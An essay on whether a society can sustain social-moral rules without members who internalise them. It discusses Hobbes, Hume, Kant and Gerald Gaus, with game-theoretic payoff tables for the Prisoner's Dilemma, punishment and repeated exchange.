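# Whether a society can sustain moral rules only if its members internalise them

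## The question, and the games used to study it

A social-moral rule, such as a rule against theft, lying or breaking promises, is one that members of a group expect one another to follow and hold one another accountable for breaking. Following such a rule often means giving up something one wants, and philosophers disagree about why enough people do it for the rules to last. Some think a rule survives only where people have internalised it, meaning that they treat the rule as a reason in itself and are motivated to follow it even when they face no sanction and it conflicts with their other goals. Others think that self-interest, repeated dealings and the threat of punishment are enough.

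The most demanding version of the claim that a society needs internalisation requires every member to internalise the rules. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons came close to this view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes his theory, people absorb a common system of values from infancy, and external sanctions then play no part in making them conform. A more modest claim is that some members must internalise the rules and that these members make the others comply. Gerald Gaus's "rule-following punishers", who follow a shared rule when enough others do and accept a loss to punish those who break it, could fill that role. The opposing view is that a society could sustain moral rules without any internalisers.

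The most demanding claim is hard to believe, because any large society contains people who keep its rules only when somebody is watching, and it still survives. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry also collects evidence that fits badly with Parsons's theory. New norms can form quickly among strangers, and people's conduct often follows what they think others expect of them more closely than their own convictions. The theory may still describe moral norms in particular, but most of the current debate is about whether a society needs some members who internalise its rules or none.

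The word "sustain" is ambiguous too. A rule might last in the sense that people keep behaving as it requires, such as by paying their debts and leaving each other's goods alone, or in the sense that they keep blaming those who break it and accepting blame when they break it themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry uses tooth brushing, a regular behaviour for which people don't hold each other accountable, to show that a shared habit is not yet a norm. The same entry reports a reverse case from Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik people. Starving hunters went out alone and avoided accepting gifts so that nobody could call on them to share. They shared little, but they would have had no reason to hide if the rule of sharing had lost its force.

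Van Schoelandt (2018), in *Moral Accountability and Social Norms*, argues that resentment is fitting only when people can reasonably expect one another to recognise the demands in question, and that shared social norms can ground this expectation. Someone who shows that self-interested people would leave each other's goods alone has explained regular behaviour, but must argue further to show that those people would have grounds to resent a thief, or would take what H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view, treating the rule as a standard for judging conduct, including their own.

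### The Foole, the knave and the devils

Thomas Hobbes raised the problem in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, through a character he calls "the Foole". The Foole accepts that people make covenants (binding agreements) and that "injustice" means breaking them, but he doubts that injustice is always unreasonable. He argues that each person has to look after his own survival and contentment, so if breaking a covenant benefits him, it is reasonable to break it. The case is clearest when the benefit puts him beyond other people's power, as when someone seizes a kingdom.

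Hobbes answers by appealing to the Foole's own interests. He sets aside promises with no security on either side and considers cases where the other party has already performed, or where some power can compel performance. He argues that an act is unreasonable if the person doing it can foresee only ruin from it, even if it happens to turn out well. He also argues that nobody can survive a condition of war without allies. A man who breaks his covenants, and so declares that he thinks it reasonable to break them, will find allies only if they misjudge him, and he cannot sensibly count on that.

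The reply works best against a Foole who makes his policy known. One who breaks his word only when he is nearly certain that nobody will find out is less obviously risking ruin. Hobbes also wanted a coercive power whose punishments would outweigh the gains from breach. He wrote that the just man has "a certain nobleness or gallantness of courage, rarely found", and scorns to owe his contentment to fraud, whereas a man who refrains from fraud out of fear remains unjust in character. So Hobbes had something like the idea of internalisation, but he seems to have thought that too few people internalise moral rules to build a society on.

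David Hume, in the *Conclusion* of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagined a more careful character, the "sensible knave", who agrees that honesty is generally the best policy but "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". Hume grants that no society could last without a regard for property, but also that a single dishonest act may add a good deal to the knave's fortune without doing society much harm. He admits that anyone who thinks this reasoning needs an answer will be hard to satisfy. He mostly describes honest people, who feel an antipathy to treachery and value their peace of mind above the profits. This explains why they are not knaves, but it gives the knave no reason to change. Hume's one argument from self-interest is that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation tend to give in to some larger temptation and lose their reputations,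 but a knave with enough self-control can avoid this.

Hume's knave lives among honest people. In a society made up only of knaves, each would still be right that his own theft makes little difference, but the thefts together could be ruinous. Moehler (2013), in *The scope of instrumental morality*, calls this the problem of compliance and treats the Foole as its standard example. Rational agents have good reason to set up a cooperative society, but once it exists, each does better by breaking its rules whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected cost. If a significant number do so, cooperation collapses and they are all worse off.

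Immanuel Kant was more optimistic. Writing in 1795 about how states might reach lasting peace, he argued that even a nation of devils could establish a state, so long as the devils were intelligent. He was answering the complaint that a republic would need citizens who were angels. The devils all need general laws to survive, but each is secretly inclined to exempt himself. The task is to organise them so that their hostile inclinations check one another and they behave in public as if they had no such inclinations. Kant thought good institutions could come before good morals, and he expected a people's morals to improve once it had a good constitution.

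Kant was writing about a state with coercive laws, though, and many social-moral rules are not enforced by courts or police. Even in a state, each devil will exempt himself from the law whenever he expects to get away with it. The judges and officers are devils too, so they need an incentive to do their jobs honestly. Kant is confident that a solution exists, but he does not work it out in that detail.

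### Selfish goals and instrumental reasoning

The Foole, the knave and the devils are all selfish. They are also narrow instrumental reasoners, who choose each act afresh by its expected effect on their own goals and give rules no independent weight. Moehler distinguishes these two traits. He defines instrumental rationality as requiring only that agents take the best means to whatever they want, all things considered, and what they want may concern other people as much as themselves. Orthodox rational choice theory, the standard economic model of decision, adds that agents consider only future consequences and approach each decision independently. This is called modular rationality, and it requires each choice to be the best one from that moment on, whatever the agent planned or promised earlier. Such an agent "follows" a rule only when doing so is most beneficial.

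An altruist can reason in this way. For example, one fundraiser might work for a malaria clinic and another for a school for blind children, with neither wanting anything for herself. They have promised not to approach each other's donors, because when both do, the donors get annoyed and both causes raise less. But each can still raise more for her own cause by quietly breaking the promise, whatever the other does. If both are narrow instrumental reasoners, both will break it, and both causes will raise less than if they had kept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the general point that members of a group who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or otherwise, may all have less success than if they had not pursued them individually. The problem arises because the fundraisers have different goals. If both cared equally about the clinic and the school, neither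 would gain by breaking the promise.

Conversely, a selfish man may still be unable to bring himself to lie because he has internalised a rule against it.

The word "narrow" excludes goals such as "keeping my promises". If those counted, anybody with a conscience would be an instrumental reasoner by definition, and there would be nothing left to argue about.

### Two games

In a mixed-motive game, all players gain from cooperation, but each gains more by cheating while the others cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example. Suppose two traders agree to exchange goods by post and will never deal with each other again. Each can send the goods (cooperate) or send an empty box (cheat). The numbers measure how well each outcome serves a trader's goals, whatever those are, with the first trader's payoff listed first.

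| | Second trader cooperates | Second trader cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **First trader cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First trader cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second trader sends the goods, the first gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by cheating. If the second sends an empty box, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by cheating. Each trader does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1, when they could both have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry labels the four payoffs temptation (5), reward (3), punishment (1) and sucker (0), and notes that only their order matters. Raising the temptation from 5 to 50 would not change the reasoning.

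In a coordination game, nobody gains by departing alone from the common practice. For example, two carters use a single-track mountain road, one hauling grain up and the other hauling stone down. When they meet, one has to back into a passing place. They could follow an uphill rule, which gives priority to the cart going up, or a downhill rule, which gives it to the cart going down. Each carter prefers the rule that spares her from backing up. But if they follow different rules, either both push forward and jam the road or both sit and wait. In each pair of payoffs, the grain carter's comes first.

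| | Stone carter follows uphill rule | Stone carter follows downhill rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Grain carter follows uphill rule** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Grain carter follows downhill rule** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose the uphill rule is already the practice. The stone carter gets 2 and would prefer the other rule, but if she alone switches she gets 0. She keeps to the uphill rule because she expects the grain carter to keep to it, and she needs no conscience or fear of a fine to do so. In *How we learn social norms*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) draw a related distinction: people usually follow conventions out of self-interest, but they may comply with social norms even when these conflict with their personal goals.

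In the Prisoner's Dilemma, expecting the other trader to cooperate does not remove the temptation to cheat, because cheating a cooperator yields 5 points and cooperating yields 3. A fine could cancel this 2-point gain. If a cheat faces a fine of size *F* with probability *p*, cheating a cooperator is worth 5 − *pF* on average, which is less than 3 only when *pF* is greater than 2. The fine therefore has to exceed 4 if half of all cheats escape, and 20 if nine in ten do. The sizes of the payoffs matter here because the calculation averages over them. Somebody also has to catch the cheats and collect the fines, which takes resources. If the traders expected to meet again, the prospect of losing future business could also cancel the gain from cheating.

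Internalisation could also make cooperation stable. Suppose both traders accept the rule "send the goods if the other does", and so value cheating a cooperator at 3 less than they otherwise would. Cheating a cooperator is then worth 2 instead of 5, while cooperating is still worth 3, whether or not anyone is looking. Mutual cooperation is now stable in the same way as the uphill rule. Mutual cheating is still stable too, because the rule does not require anyone to send goods to a cheat, so each trader still needs some assurance that the other will comply.

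### What it is to internalise a rule

Subtracting 3 points does not explain what goes on in the person. In *Internalizing rules*, Paulson (2024) complains that philosophers have mostly listed the signs of internalisation, such as guilt, without explaining what connects them. In his account, the learner gradually takes over the work of instruction from the teacher.

At first someone else gives the instructions, such as an adult showing a child how to hold a baseball bat. Children of two or three will repeat such instructions aloud while doing something else. At four or five they begin to act on what they tell themselves. Paulson explains this change by saying that children become able to switch between two roles, imagining themselves as the instructor to give the instruction and then switching back to respond to it. Soon afterwards they start correcting others. The spoken instructions later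 become inner speech, and with enough practice even that disappears. The learner then sees a situation as one that calls for a certain act, much as a practised musician reads notes without reciting what the lines of the stave stand for.

Moral rules involve feelings because breaking them affects other people, who resent it. Paulson imagines the treasurer of a charity who feels tempted to embezzle. The treasurer has partly internalised the rule against it, so the thought sets off an imagined lecture from a stern and disappointed authority. The treasurer takes on that authority's indignation and feels compunction before the act, or guilt after it. The authority need not be a particular person, since any member of the moral community could make the criticism. Paulson suspects that most adults often still need such a lecture. Part of his account relies on a disputed hypothesis about how the brain's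 sensory systems support thought, but the sequence from teacher to inner speech does not depend on it.

The last stage of this process closely resembles habit, and Paulson's examples of full internalisation include tying one's shoes. Internalising a social-moral rule takes more than following it automatically. Someone who forgets to brush his teeth does not usually feel guilty towards anyone or blame others for the same lapse, and he can drop the habit as soon as it stops being useful.

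Fear of punishment is easier to distinguish from internalisation. Kelly, in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, describes a driver who loves speed but stays under 55 miles an hour to avoid a ticket. She speeds up where she knows there are no police. A driver who had internalised the limit would feel some pull to keep to it there too.

Wanting to be liked can be harder to detect, since people may not notice it in themselves. The psychologist Herbert Kelman built a model of social influence around this difficulty, and he looks back on it in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2005). He distinguishes compliance, where people seek a reward or approval; identification, where they want to maintain a relationship that helps define who they are; and internalisation, where the behaviour fits their own values. In an experiment he published in 1958, Black college freshmen heard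 a recorded interview about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. Different groups heard a speaker who seemed to control rewards, one who seemed attractive, or one who seemed credible. Students influenced by the speaker who seemed to control rewards showed it only when they answered under his surveillance. The attractive speaker's influence appeared only when the students had him in mind. The credible speaker's influence appeared whether or not he was monitoring their answers or they had him in mind.

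The experiment measured participants' opinions after they heard a single recording, so it gives no direct evidence about whether people keep rules when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. Kelman also uses "internalisation" more broadly than the dispute about moral rules requires. He includes adopting a behaviour because it promotes one's values, which someone who reasons in a narrowly instrumental way could do.

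Some people may well treat guilt as just another sanction, to be avoided like a fine. The test for the treasurer is whether she would embezzle if she could take a pill that removed the guilt. If she would, guilt was only a sanction to her, and she gave the rule itself no weight.

Internalising a rule does not guarantee obedience either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives the example of a diner who feels the pull of a norm to tip 20% but leaves nothing to save money. Another diner might leave the full tip only because his date is watching. In both cases, the tip is a misleading guide to whether the diner has internalised the norm.

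## The argument that social rules need people who internalise them

Gerald Gaus, in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), argues that large societies can cooperate only if enough people care about moral rules for their own sake. Gaus, an American philosopher, drew on game theory, experimental psychology and theories of cultural evolution as much as on other philosophers. In his *Précis* of the book, he agrees with Hobbes and his successors about how people who each pursue their own goals can all end up worse off. He rejects their view that such people can solve this problem by reasoning their way to an agreed morality.

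### Why instrumental reasoners break rules they value

Suppose the two traders understand their situation perfectly. On Monday each promises to send the goods on Friday. Both are glad to promise, since each does better if both keep their word than if both break it. By Friday the promises are in the past, and each trader still does better by cheating, whatever the other does. A modularly rational trader therefore cheats. A more solemn promise would not help, nor would a second promise to keep the first, because by Friday that would be in the past too.

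The traders fail even though neither doubts the rule's value. Gaus considers several attempts to defend instrumental reasoning. As Costa (2017) recounts in *Context Dependence in Gaus's Evolutionary Account of Public Reason*, David Gauthier proposed that sticking to a plan can be rational because having such plans makes one's life go better, but Gaus thinks this only changes what "rational" means. Other theorists rely on repeated dealings and reputation, but Gaus doubts that these can support cooperation in large groups, where people often know little about each other.

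An instrumental reasoner might also try to change herself. If other people can tell who is trustworthy, a trader's best choice might be to take a pill that makes her care about keeping promises. Taking the pill is modularly rational, since it is the best choice from that moment on. But this is not a counterexample to Gaus, because once the pill works she is no longer a narrow instrumental reasoner. Joining a strict religious community can have the same effect more slowly. So instrumental reasoners may have good reason to internalise the rules, or to raise their children to internalise them, even if they can't keep the rules while they reason instrumentally.

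### Five conditions for a social-moral rule

In *The Priority of Social Morality*, Gaus says what it takes for a rule to be a genuine social-moral rule for a particular person, whom he calls Betty. He gives five conditions:

1. Betty recognises it as a rule that covers certain circumstances.
2. In those circumstances she typically has a reason that moves her to follow the rule instead of just pursuing her own goals.
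3. Her own moral convictions endorse it.
4. She believes that enough of her group follow it.
5. She believes that enough of her group expect her to follow it.

Hume's knave could meet most of these conditions. He knows the rule against theft and when it applies, believes most people keep it, and knows they expect him to keep it too. He may approve of it, since he agrees that society could not last without it. He fails only the second condition, because the rule itself never moves him to pass up a profitable theft. The word "typically" allows for ordinary people who sometimes give in to temptation.

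The fourth and fifth conditions mean that Gaus's internalisers don't have to be exceptionally virtuous. If Betty finds that most of her neighbours have stopped keeping a rule, it stops being a social-moral rule for her, and she can stop keeping it without any change in her character.

But the second condition is part of the definition, so a social-moral rule in Gaus's sense trivially needs people who give it some weight. The further claim that a society must have such rules needs an argument. A society might manage with what Gaus calls external rules, which people understand and see the purpose of but follow only to avoid punishment by others. Gaus adds that social-moral rules, unlike many other social norms, support guilt, resentment and indignation, so a society with only external rules would differ from ours in more than people's private motives.

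### How people who keep rules could spread

Gaus's own solution is that people can come to keep rules through evolution, without having to reason their way to it. Following a suggestion by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, he argues that a way of behaving can spread because people who behave that way do better overall, even though some of their individual acts are bad for them. Modular rationality is a requirement on choices, so it does not apply to an evolutionary process. Moehler presents this evolution as social and cultural, so the behaviour could spread through imitation and upbringing.

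People who only follow the rules would not last long in such a process. They gain by cooperating with each other, but a cheat who joins them gains more, and over time cheats take over. Gaus's answer is the rule-following punisher, who follows the rules and also punishes cheats.

To illustrate this with the traders' payoffs, suppose that a punisher who receives an empty box gives up 1 to make the cheat lose 3. The argument does not depend on these exact figures. Each entry in the table is the payoff to the person named at the start of the row.

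| | Meets a simple rule follower | Meets a rule-following punisher | Meets a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple rule follower** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Rule-following punisher** | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| **Cheat** | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose people meet at random and nine in ten are simple rule followers, while the rest are cheats. The followers average 2.7 and the cheats 4.6, so cheats become more common. If nine in ten are punishers instead, the punishers average 2.6 and the cheats only 1.9, so cheats become rarer. The punishers then have fewer people to punish, and what they lose by punishing falls towards zero.

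Everyone in a society of punishers gets 3, and everyone in a society of cheats gets 1. According to Moehler, Gaus concludes that people best serve their own goals by belonging to a group made up mostly of rule-following punishers. But this compares whole societies, and a person may do best by living among punishers without being one.

Henrich and Boyd call people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others "second-order free riders". In the table, simple rule followers are free riders of this kind. They do slightly better than punishers whenever there are any cheats. If one person in a hundred cheats, followers in a population made up mostly of punishers average 2.97 and punishers 2.96. The difference is tiny, but nothing in the table favours punishers. If simple followers come to make up more than a third of a population with almost no cheats, cheating becomes profitable again. Gaus,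 in *Retributive Justice and Social Cooperation*, accepts that cooperators who don't punish do better than those who do, and he describes punishers as supplying a public good, which benefits people whether or not they contribute to it. Costa mentions one possible remedy, punishing those who fail to punish.

It is also hard to see how the process starts. With these payoffs, punishers do better than cheats only when they make up more than two thirds of a population of just those two types. A lone punisher among cheats gets −1 from each encounter, while the cheats get 1 from one another. Gaus's punishers follow a rule only when enough others do, so a few of them could avoid these losses by holding back, but then they would not help establish the rule. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, raise this problem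 for models in which punishers act alone and unconditionally. They point out that real people often punish a free rider together, when doing so is worthwhile, and argue that such punishment can spread even when punishers are rare. Bowles and Gintis (2003), in *The evolution of cooperation in heterogeneous populations*, had already found in simulations that people who obey a norm and punish its violators were very likely to spread even when they were few at first, under conditions meant to resemble human life over the 100,000 years before farming.

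So there are ways for punishers to become common, though they rely on more than the simple comparison of payoffs.

### Cheats in small bands

The political theorist Russell Hardin thought that cooperation rests mainly on conventions that people keep out of self-interest. He complained that accounts like Gaus's depend on dubious claims about moral commitment, and he described the sense of justice in John Rawls's theory as a "magical" addition. In *The Priority of Social Morality*, Gaus replies by looking first at very small groups. These ought to be the easiest cases for Hardin, since people in a band of hunters know each other well, meet every day and can see most of what the others do. Gaus argues that even these groups rely on internalised rules to cooperate and keep cheats in check.

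One of his cases comes from *The Forest People*, the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of his life with the Mbuti, who hunted with nets in the Ituri forest of central Africa. Families set their nets side by side in a long arc, and others drove the animals towards them. A hunter named Cephu slipped away, put his net in front of the rest and caught the first animals as they fled. When the others found out, they jeered at him back at the camp, and nobody offered him a seat. Cephu protested that he was an important man, the chief of his own band, and deserved a better place in the line. They replied that a chief could take his band and hunt somewhere else. His few families could not run a net hunt by themselves, so he apologised and gave up his meat. Later that night somebody took him some food, and he joined in the singing.

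Cephu's behaviour fits Hardin's view quite well. He cheated when he thought he could get away with it and gave in when he faced expulsion. Gaus notes that the anthropologist Christopher Boehm wondered whether Cephu was something of a psychopath, unable to internalise moral rules. If the story shows internalisation, it does so through the other hunters, who treated the theft as an outrage and did not need to work out whether shaming him was worth the trouble. Gaus remarks that the hunters' anger builds up and then cools off. This fits the idea that they were responding to a wrong, since they stopped once Cephu had admitted it and made it good.

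But the hunters also had plenty to gain from punishing Cephu. If he had kept the meat, he might have moved his net again the next day, and so might others. Jeering carries little risk when everyone joins in. Shrewd, entirely selfish hunters might have treated him much the same way, though it is less clear why they would have felt so angry.

Execution is a more burdensome punishment. Gaus reports that about half of the hunter-gatherer societies in Boehm's database are coded as having practised it. The real share may be much higher, because central governments treat an execution by a band as murder, which gives people a reason to hide it. Women seldom took part in the killing, but they typically joined the discussions that led to it. Among the societies that executed people, repeated murder was the second most commonly reported capital offence.

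Fear can explain why a potential murderer in such a band would restrain himself. Self-interest less easily explains why anyone agrees to kill a man who has killed before and may have relatives, since each member of the band would be safer if somebody else did it. The discussions beforehand also suggest that people were applying a shared standard, not merely taking revenge for one family. Gaus follows Boehm in thinking that tit-for-tat between individuals is often a poor basis for cooperation because it sets off cycles of conflict.

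Still, a count of executions doesn't record motives. Removing a repeat murderer makes everyone in a small band safer, perhaps by enough that a few people would do it for that reason alone. If every member had internalised the rule against killing, the band would not have needed executions. The data support a mixed picture, in which some people restrain themselves only out of fear, some don't restrain themselves at all, and others are willing to act against those who don't.

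In joint work, the anthropologist Manvir Singh offers a different reading of punishment in small societies, proposing that its function is to restore cooperation between the offender and the victim and limit conflict between them, and that people have been too quick to assume that it enforces group norms. The proposal draws on reports of 97 transgressions among the Kiowa of North America and 302 among the Mentawai of Indonesia, and on accounts of retribution among the Nuer, who are herders. If the proposal is right, a fine might often be two families settling a quarrel because each needs the other. Cephu's case only partly fits, since the whole camp turned on him, but it did end with his return to the group. Executions cannot restore cooperation between the offender and anyone else.

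Gaus's further reason for thinking that fear is not enough is that a cheat may retaliate when punished. He cites experiments in which people took money from a partner, who then punished them. They took less the next time only if they had thought the taking unfair. Fear of further punishment should also have deterred those who saw nothing wrong in it. If the pattern holds more widely, sanctions work partly by reminding people of a rule they already accept, so a society with only external rules would need harsher sanctions and would face more retaliation.

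### Rules where nobody is tempted

Gaus also thinks moral rules can help where self-interest already favours cooperation. He uses the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose half a stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. If each expects the other to stay, both do best by staying, so hunting the stag is stable without any rule. This is a coordination game like the carters' game, but it is riskier because the hare is always available.

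But people make mistakes. Game theorists use the term "trembling hand" for a small chance that a player does something other than what he intended. If the other hunter fails to stay with probability *e*, waiting for the stag is worth 4(1 − *e*) on average, which is more than 3 only if *e* is less than a quarter. Each hunter also has to think about what the other is thinking. If he suspects that his partner has lost confidence in him, he will expect the partner to leave and may go after a hare himself.

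Now suppose the hunters accept a moral rule against deserting their partner, and breaking it would trouble them as much as losing 1. Going after a hare is then worth 2, and each hunter stays as long as *e* is below a half. Each can also be more confident that the other will stay, because he knows the other accepts the rule.

A fine of 1 for desertion would change the numbers in the same way, and the hunters could easily identify a deserter. So the example shows that something has to make up for people's doubts about each other, and internalisation is one thing that could. Unlike a fine, it works without anyone enforcing it. Rules do less in this argument than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They make cooperation more robust, but many hunters could probably cooperate without them.

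### Whether punishers must keep the rules themselves

According to Moehler, Gaus concedes that only some members of a society need to be rule-following punishers, provided there are enough of them to maintain large-scale cooperation when free riders are present. In *The Priority of Social Morality*, Gaus also notes that plausible models of internalisation often end with a population divided between internalisers and more opportunistic people. In Bowles and Gintis's simulations, selfish agents, cooperators who never punish and norm-followers who punish could persist together in substantial numbers.

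The concession makes Gaus's view easier to believe, but it raises a difficulty about what the evolutionary model shows. The cheats in the table cheat everybody, even when they are certain to suffer for it. A narrow instrumental reasoner would send the goods to punishers who would catch her, because she gets 3 by sending them and 2 by cheating. But suppose that in one exchange out of five nobody could prove she had sent an empty box. She would cheat in those exchanges and get 5. Her average among punishers would then be 3.4, while punishers get 3 from one another. So even if punishers drive out the cheats who cheat everybody, opportunists like her can do better than the punishers and could be expected to spread.

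Her type cannot spread without limit, because she never punishes anyone. She loses 1 by punishing a cheat after the harm is done, and gains nothing if she will never meet the cheat again. Suppose a fraction *k* of her trading partners would punish her, but she can't tell which ones. When her partner is about to send the goods, cheating openly is worth 5 − 3*k* on average, so she plays fair only while *k* is more than two thirds. If a punished cheat lost 10 instead of 3, one punisher in five would be enough to keep her honest. The share of punishers a society needs therefore depends heavily on how severely they can punish.

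Gaus's argument is strongest for dealings that people don't expect to repeat. In these dealings, somebody has to be willing to take on the burden of punishing others for no further benefit, and a narrow instrumental reasoner won't do it. In *Retributive Justice and Social Cooperation*, Gaus concludes that cooperation would be a mystery if people cared only about present and future payoffs, and never about what someone had already done.

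However, a punisher doesn't have to follow the rules himself. A trader might fly into a rage whenever somebody cheats him and accept a loss to get even, yet cheat others whenever he can do it safely. He deters open cheating as effectively as one of Gaus's punishers and ends up better off than they do. A society of such hypocrites might have a good deal of honest trade in public but also much theft in private. Its members would hold each other accountable, so in one sense they would sustain the rule, but none of them would have internalised it, at least as a rule for their own conduct. Gaus's evolutionary story combines following rules and punishing cheats in a single type of person, and he would need a further argument to show why the two should go together.

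*On Theorizing about Public Reason* (Gaus 2013) offers material for such an argument. Gaus follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson in distinguishing resentment from mere hostility. To resent someone, you have to believe that he showed ill will or a lack of regard, and according to Gaus this means supposing that he could have seen for himself that he ought not to act as he did. The raging trader can't coherently think this about the people who cheat him while thinking that he himself has no reason to play fair in the same circumstances. If he drops the moral claim, he is left only with a dislike of losing money, and nothing stops him from being equally angry with an honest competitor. A group whose anger follows shared rules can punish the right people and avoid endless retaliation.

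This is a good reason to think that punishers need some grasp of a common standard, but it is less clear that they need to live up to it. People can sincerely resent dishonesty in others while excusing their own.

### From the failure of instrumental reasoning to internalisation

Gaus argues, roughly, that a society of narrow instrumental reasoners could not maintain the social-moral rules that large-scale cooperation depends on. Large societies do cooperate, so their members can't all be narrow instrumental reasoners, and some of them must care about rules.

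The final step doesn't quite follow, because someone can fail to be a narrow instrumental reasoner without having internalised any moral rule; she may act from habit. A trader who has always sent the goods might never think about sending an empty box, and if she doesn't choose each act afresh, she never begins the reasoning that defeated the two traders. Evolution could favour habit as easily as conscience, since whether a type spreads depends only on how its members behave. But a habit is likely to last only while nothing draws attention to it. Someone offered a fortune to break a habit will probably stop and think, and then she needs a reason to keep to it.

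Another candidate is the state, which could keep even purely calculating traders honest by punishing cheats. In "It Can't Be Rational Choice All the Way Down" (2018), a chapter on the work of the economist James Buchanan, Gaus argues that this reverses the proper order. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2018), he describes moral orders as "outside of, and in an important sense prior to, political and legal order", and he credits the nineteenth-century philosopher T. H. Green with warning that people who overlook this will mistake the state for the source of individual rights. The point helps against Kant's devils. If only the fear of punishment keeps their judges honest, somebody has to watch the judges, and somebody else has to watch the watchers. The chain has to end in people who do their job for another reason, or loop back so that the officials watch one another.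 Gaus needs to show that such a loop would not hold. The priority of informal rules also doesn't show that people have internalised them, since Hardin could agree that convention comes before law and say that self-interest supports the conventions.

In his replies to critics, Gaus describes social morality as a technology for living together, and he holds that an actual shared rule can serve this purpose but an ideal rule that nobody follows cannot. He also says that a reflective person should judge for herself whether her society's rules deserve to be internalised, and that people too indoctrinated by their society to question its rules are dominated by them. But an indoctrinated population might keep its rules very reliably. Gaus's requirement that people be able to endorse the rules they internalise therefore describes what makes a morality acceptable to free people, and perhaps what makes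 their resentment reasonable. He has not shown that rules would collapse if people could not endorse them, except where people already habitually question them.

Moehler agrees with much of Gaus's case, including that purely instrumental reasoners are unlikely to establish or maintain traditional social morality and that it seems at least some people must be rule-following punishers. But he objects to drawing a general conclusion about instrumental morality. Gaus set out to explain the morality that people already have, and they have it partly because they share some moral ideals. Where people share no such ideals and have only an end in common, such as peace, Moehler thinks instrumental reasoning may be all they can appeal to. Costa thinks the laboratory experiments Gaus relies on are not enough to establish that people are rule-following punishers in ordinary life, although he does not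 think they refute the idea.

The first premise is more contentious than the gap at the end. The two traders met only once, and so did the members of the population in the table. If they had expected to meet again, a narrow instrumental reasoner might have had reasons of her own both to send the goods and to punish a cheat.

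## The argument that self-interest and sanctions are enough

Unlike the two traders, most people deal with neighbours, customers and colleagues whom they expect to see again. Philosophers and economists who think a society could manage without internalisation start from this fact. They argue that the prospect of losing tomorrow's business by cheating today can keep people to moral rules, a role Gaus assigns to conscience.

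### Conventions

David Hume set out an early version of the argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In his example, two men rowing a boat pull in time without having promised to, because neither gets anywhere by rowing alone. Hume thought rules of property developed similarly, as people found they did better by leaving each other's goods alone so long as others did the same. In his account, self-interest gets the rules started, but people also come to approve of justice out of sympathy with the public interest.

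The American philosopher David Lewis developed this idea with game theory in *Convention* (1969). According to *Normativity and Instrumentalism in David Lewis' Convention* (Amadae, 2011), Lewis hoped to show how a social institution could hold together without an agreement or the threat of sanctions. Language was his clearest case, since people couldn't have agreed on the meanings of their first words without already having words. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity that people keep up because they want to coordinate and expect others to do their part. It is also arbitrary, because some other regularity would have served. The carters' uphill rule qualifies, since a downhill rule would also have kept the road clear.

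Amadae objects that Lewis reduces normativity, the felt obligation to follow a norm, to the satisfaction of preferences. Someone who counts correctly is meeting a shared standard, whether or not the right answer brings her any reward. This may be a good objection to Lewis's account of what norms are, but it doesn't show that drivers would stop keeping to the right if they felt no obligation to, so it doesn't refute the narrower claim that the behaviour would last.

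The bigger difficulty is that people can gain by breaking many moral rules. A man who drives on the wrong side of the road endangers himself, whereas a thief usually makes a profit. Russell Hardin nevertheless extended the idea of convention to cooperation in general, and he read Hume as having seen that repeated dealings could make honest exchange a convention too. He explained government in a similar way, arguing that officials go along with one another, and citizens with the officials, because anyone who resisted alone would be worse off.

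Gaus notes that Hardin also doubted whether systems of moral rules could keep up with a changing society. A rule has to specify a type of act, and a dynamic economy keeps producing new types. A merchant offered an unfamiliar kind of contract may find that no rule covers it, but he can still ask how cheating would affect his business.

### How repetition can make honesty pay

Suppose the two traders exchange goods every month, with the same payoffs as before and no fixed last month. Each trader values a payoff next month at δ (delta) times the same payoff this month, where δ is between 0 and 1. Her δ depends on how patient she is and how likely she thinks they are to trade again next month. If she doesn't mind waiting but thinks there is a one in ten chance each month that their dealings will end, her δ is 0.9.

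Both traders adopt a policy that game theorists call "grim trigger". They send the goods until somebody cheats, and after that they never send them again. A trader who stays honest gets 3 every month, which is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If he cheats now, he gets 5 this month and 1 in every later month, which is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Honesty is at least as good as cheating when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5.

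This assumes that the other trader always notices. Suppose instead that she discovers a breach with probability *q*, and otherwise blames the post and carries on. The cheat gains 2 this month. With probability *q* he then gets 1 instead of 3 in every later month, and these losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) in total. Honesty pays when *q* × 2δ/(1 − δ) is at least 2, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q*).

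| Chance of discovery | Lowest weight on next month | Months a perfectly patient trader must expect the dealings to last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.05 | about 0.95 | 21 |

Vanderschraaf (2007), in *Covenants and reputations*, proves a more general result for communities whose members change partners. With these payoffs, his condition reduces to this one if everybody finds a partner in every round. A trader who finds a partner only half the time has half as much future business to lose, which has the same effect as halving *q*.

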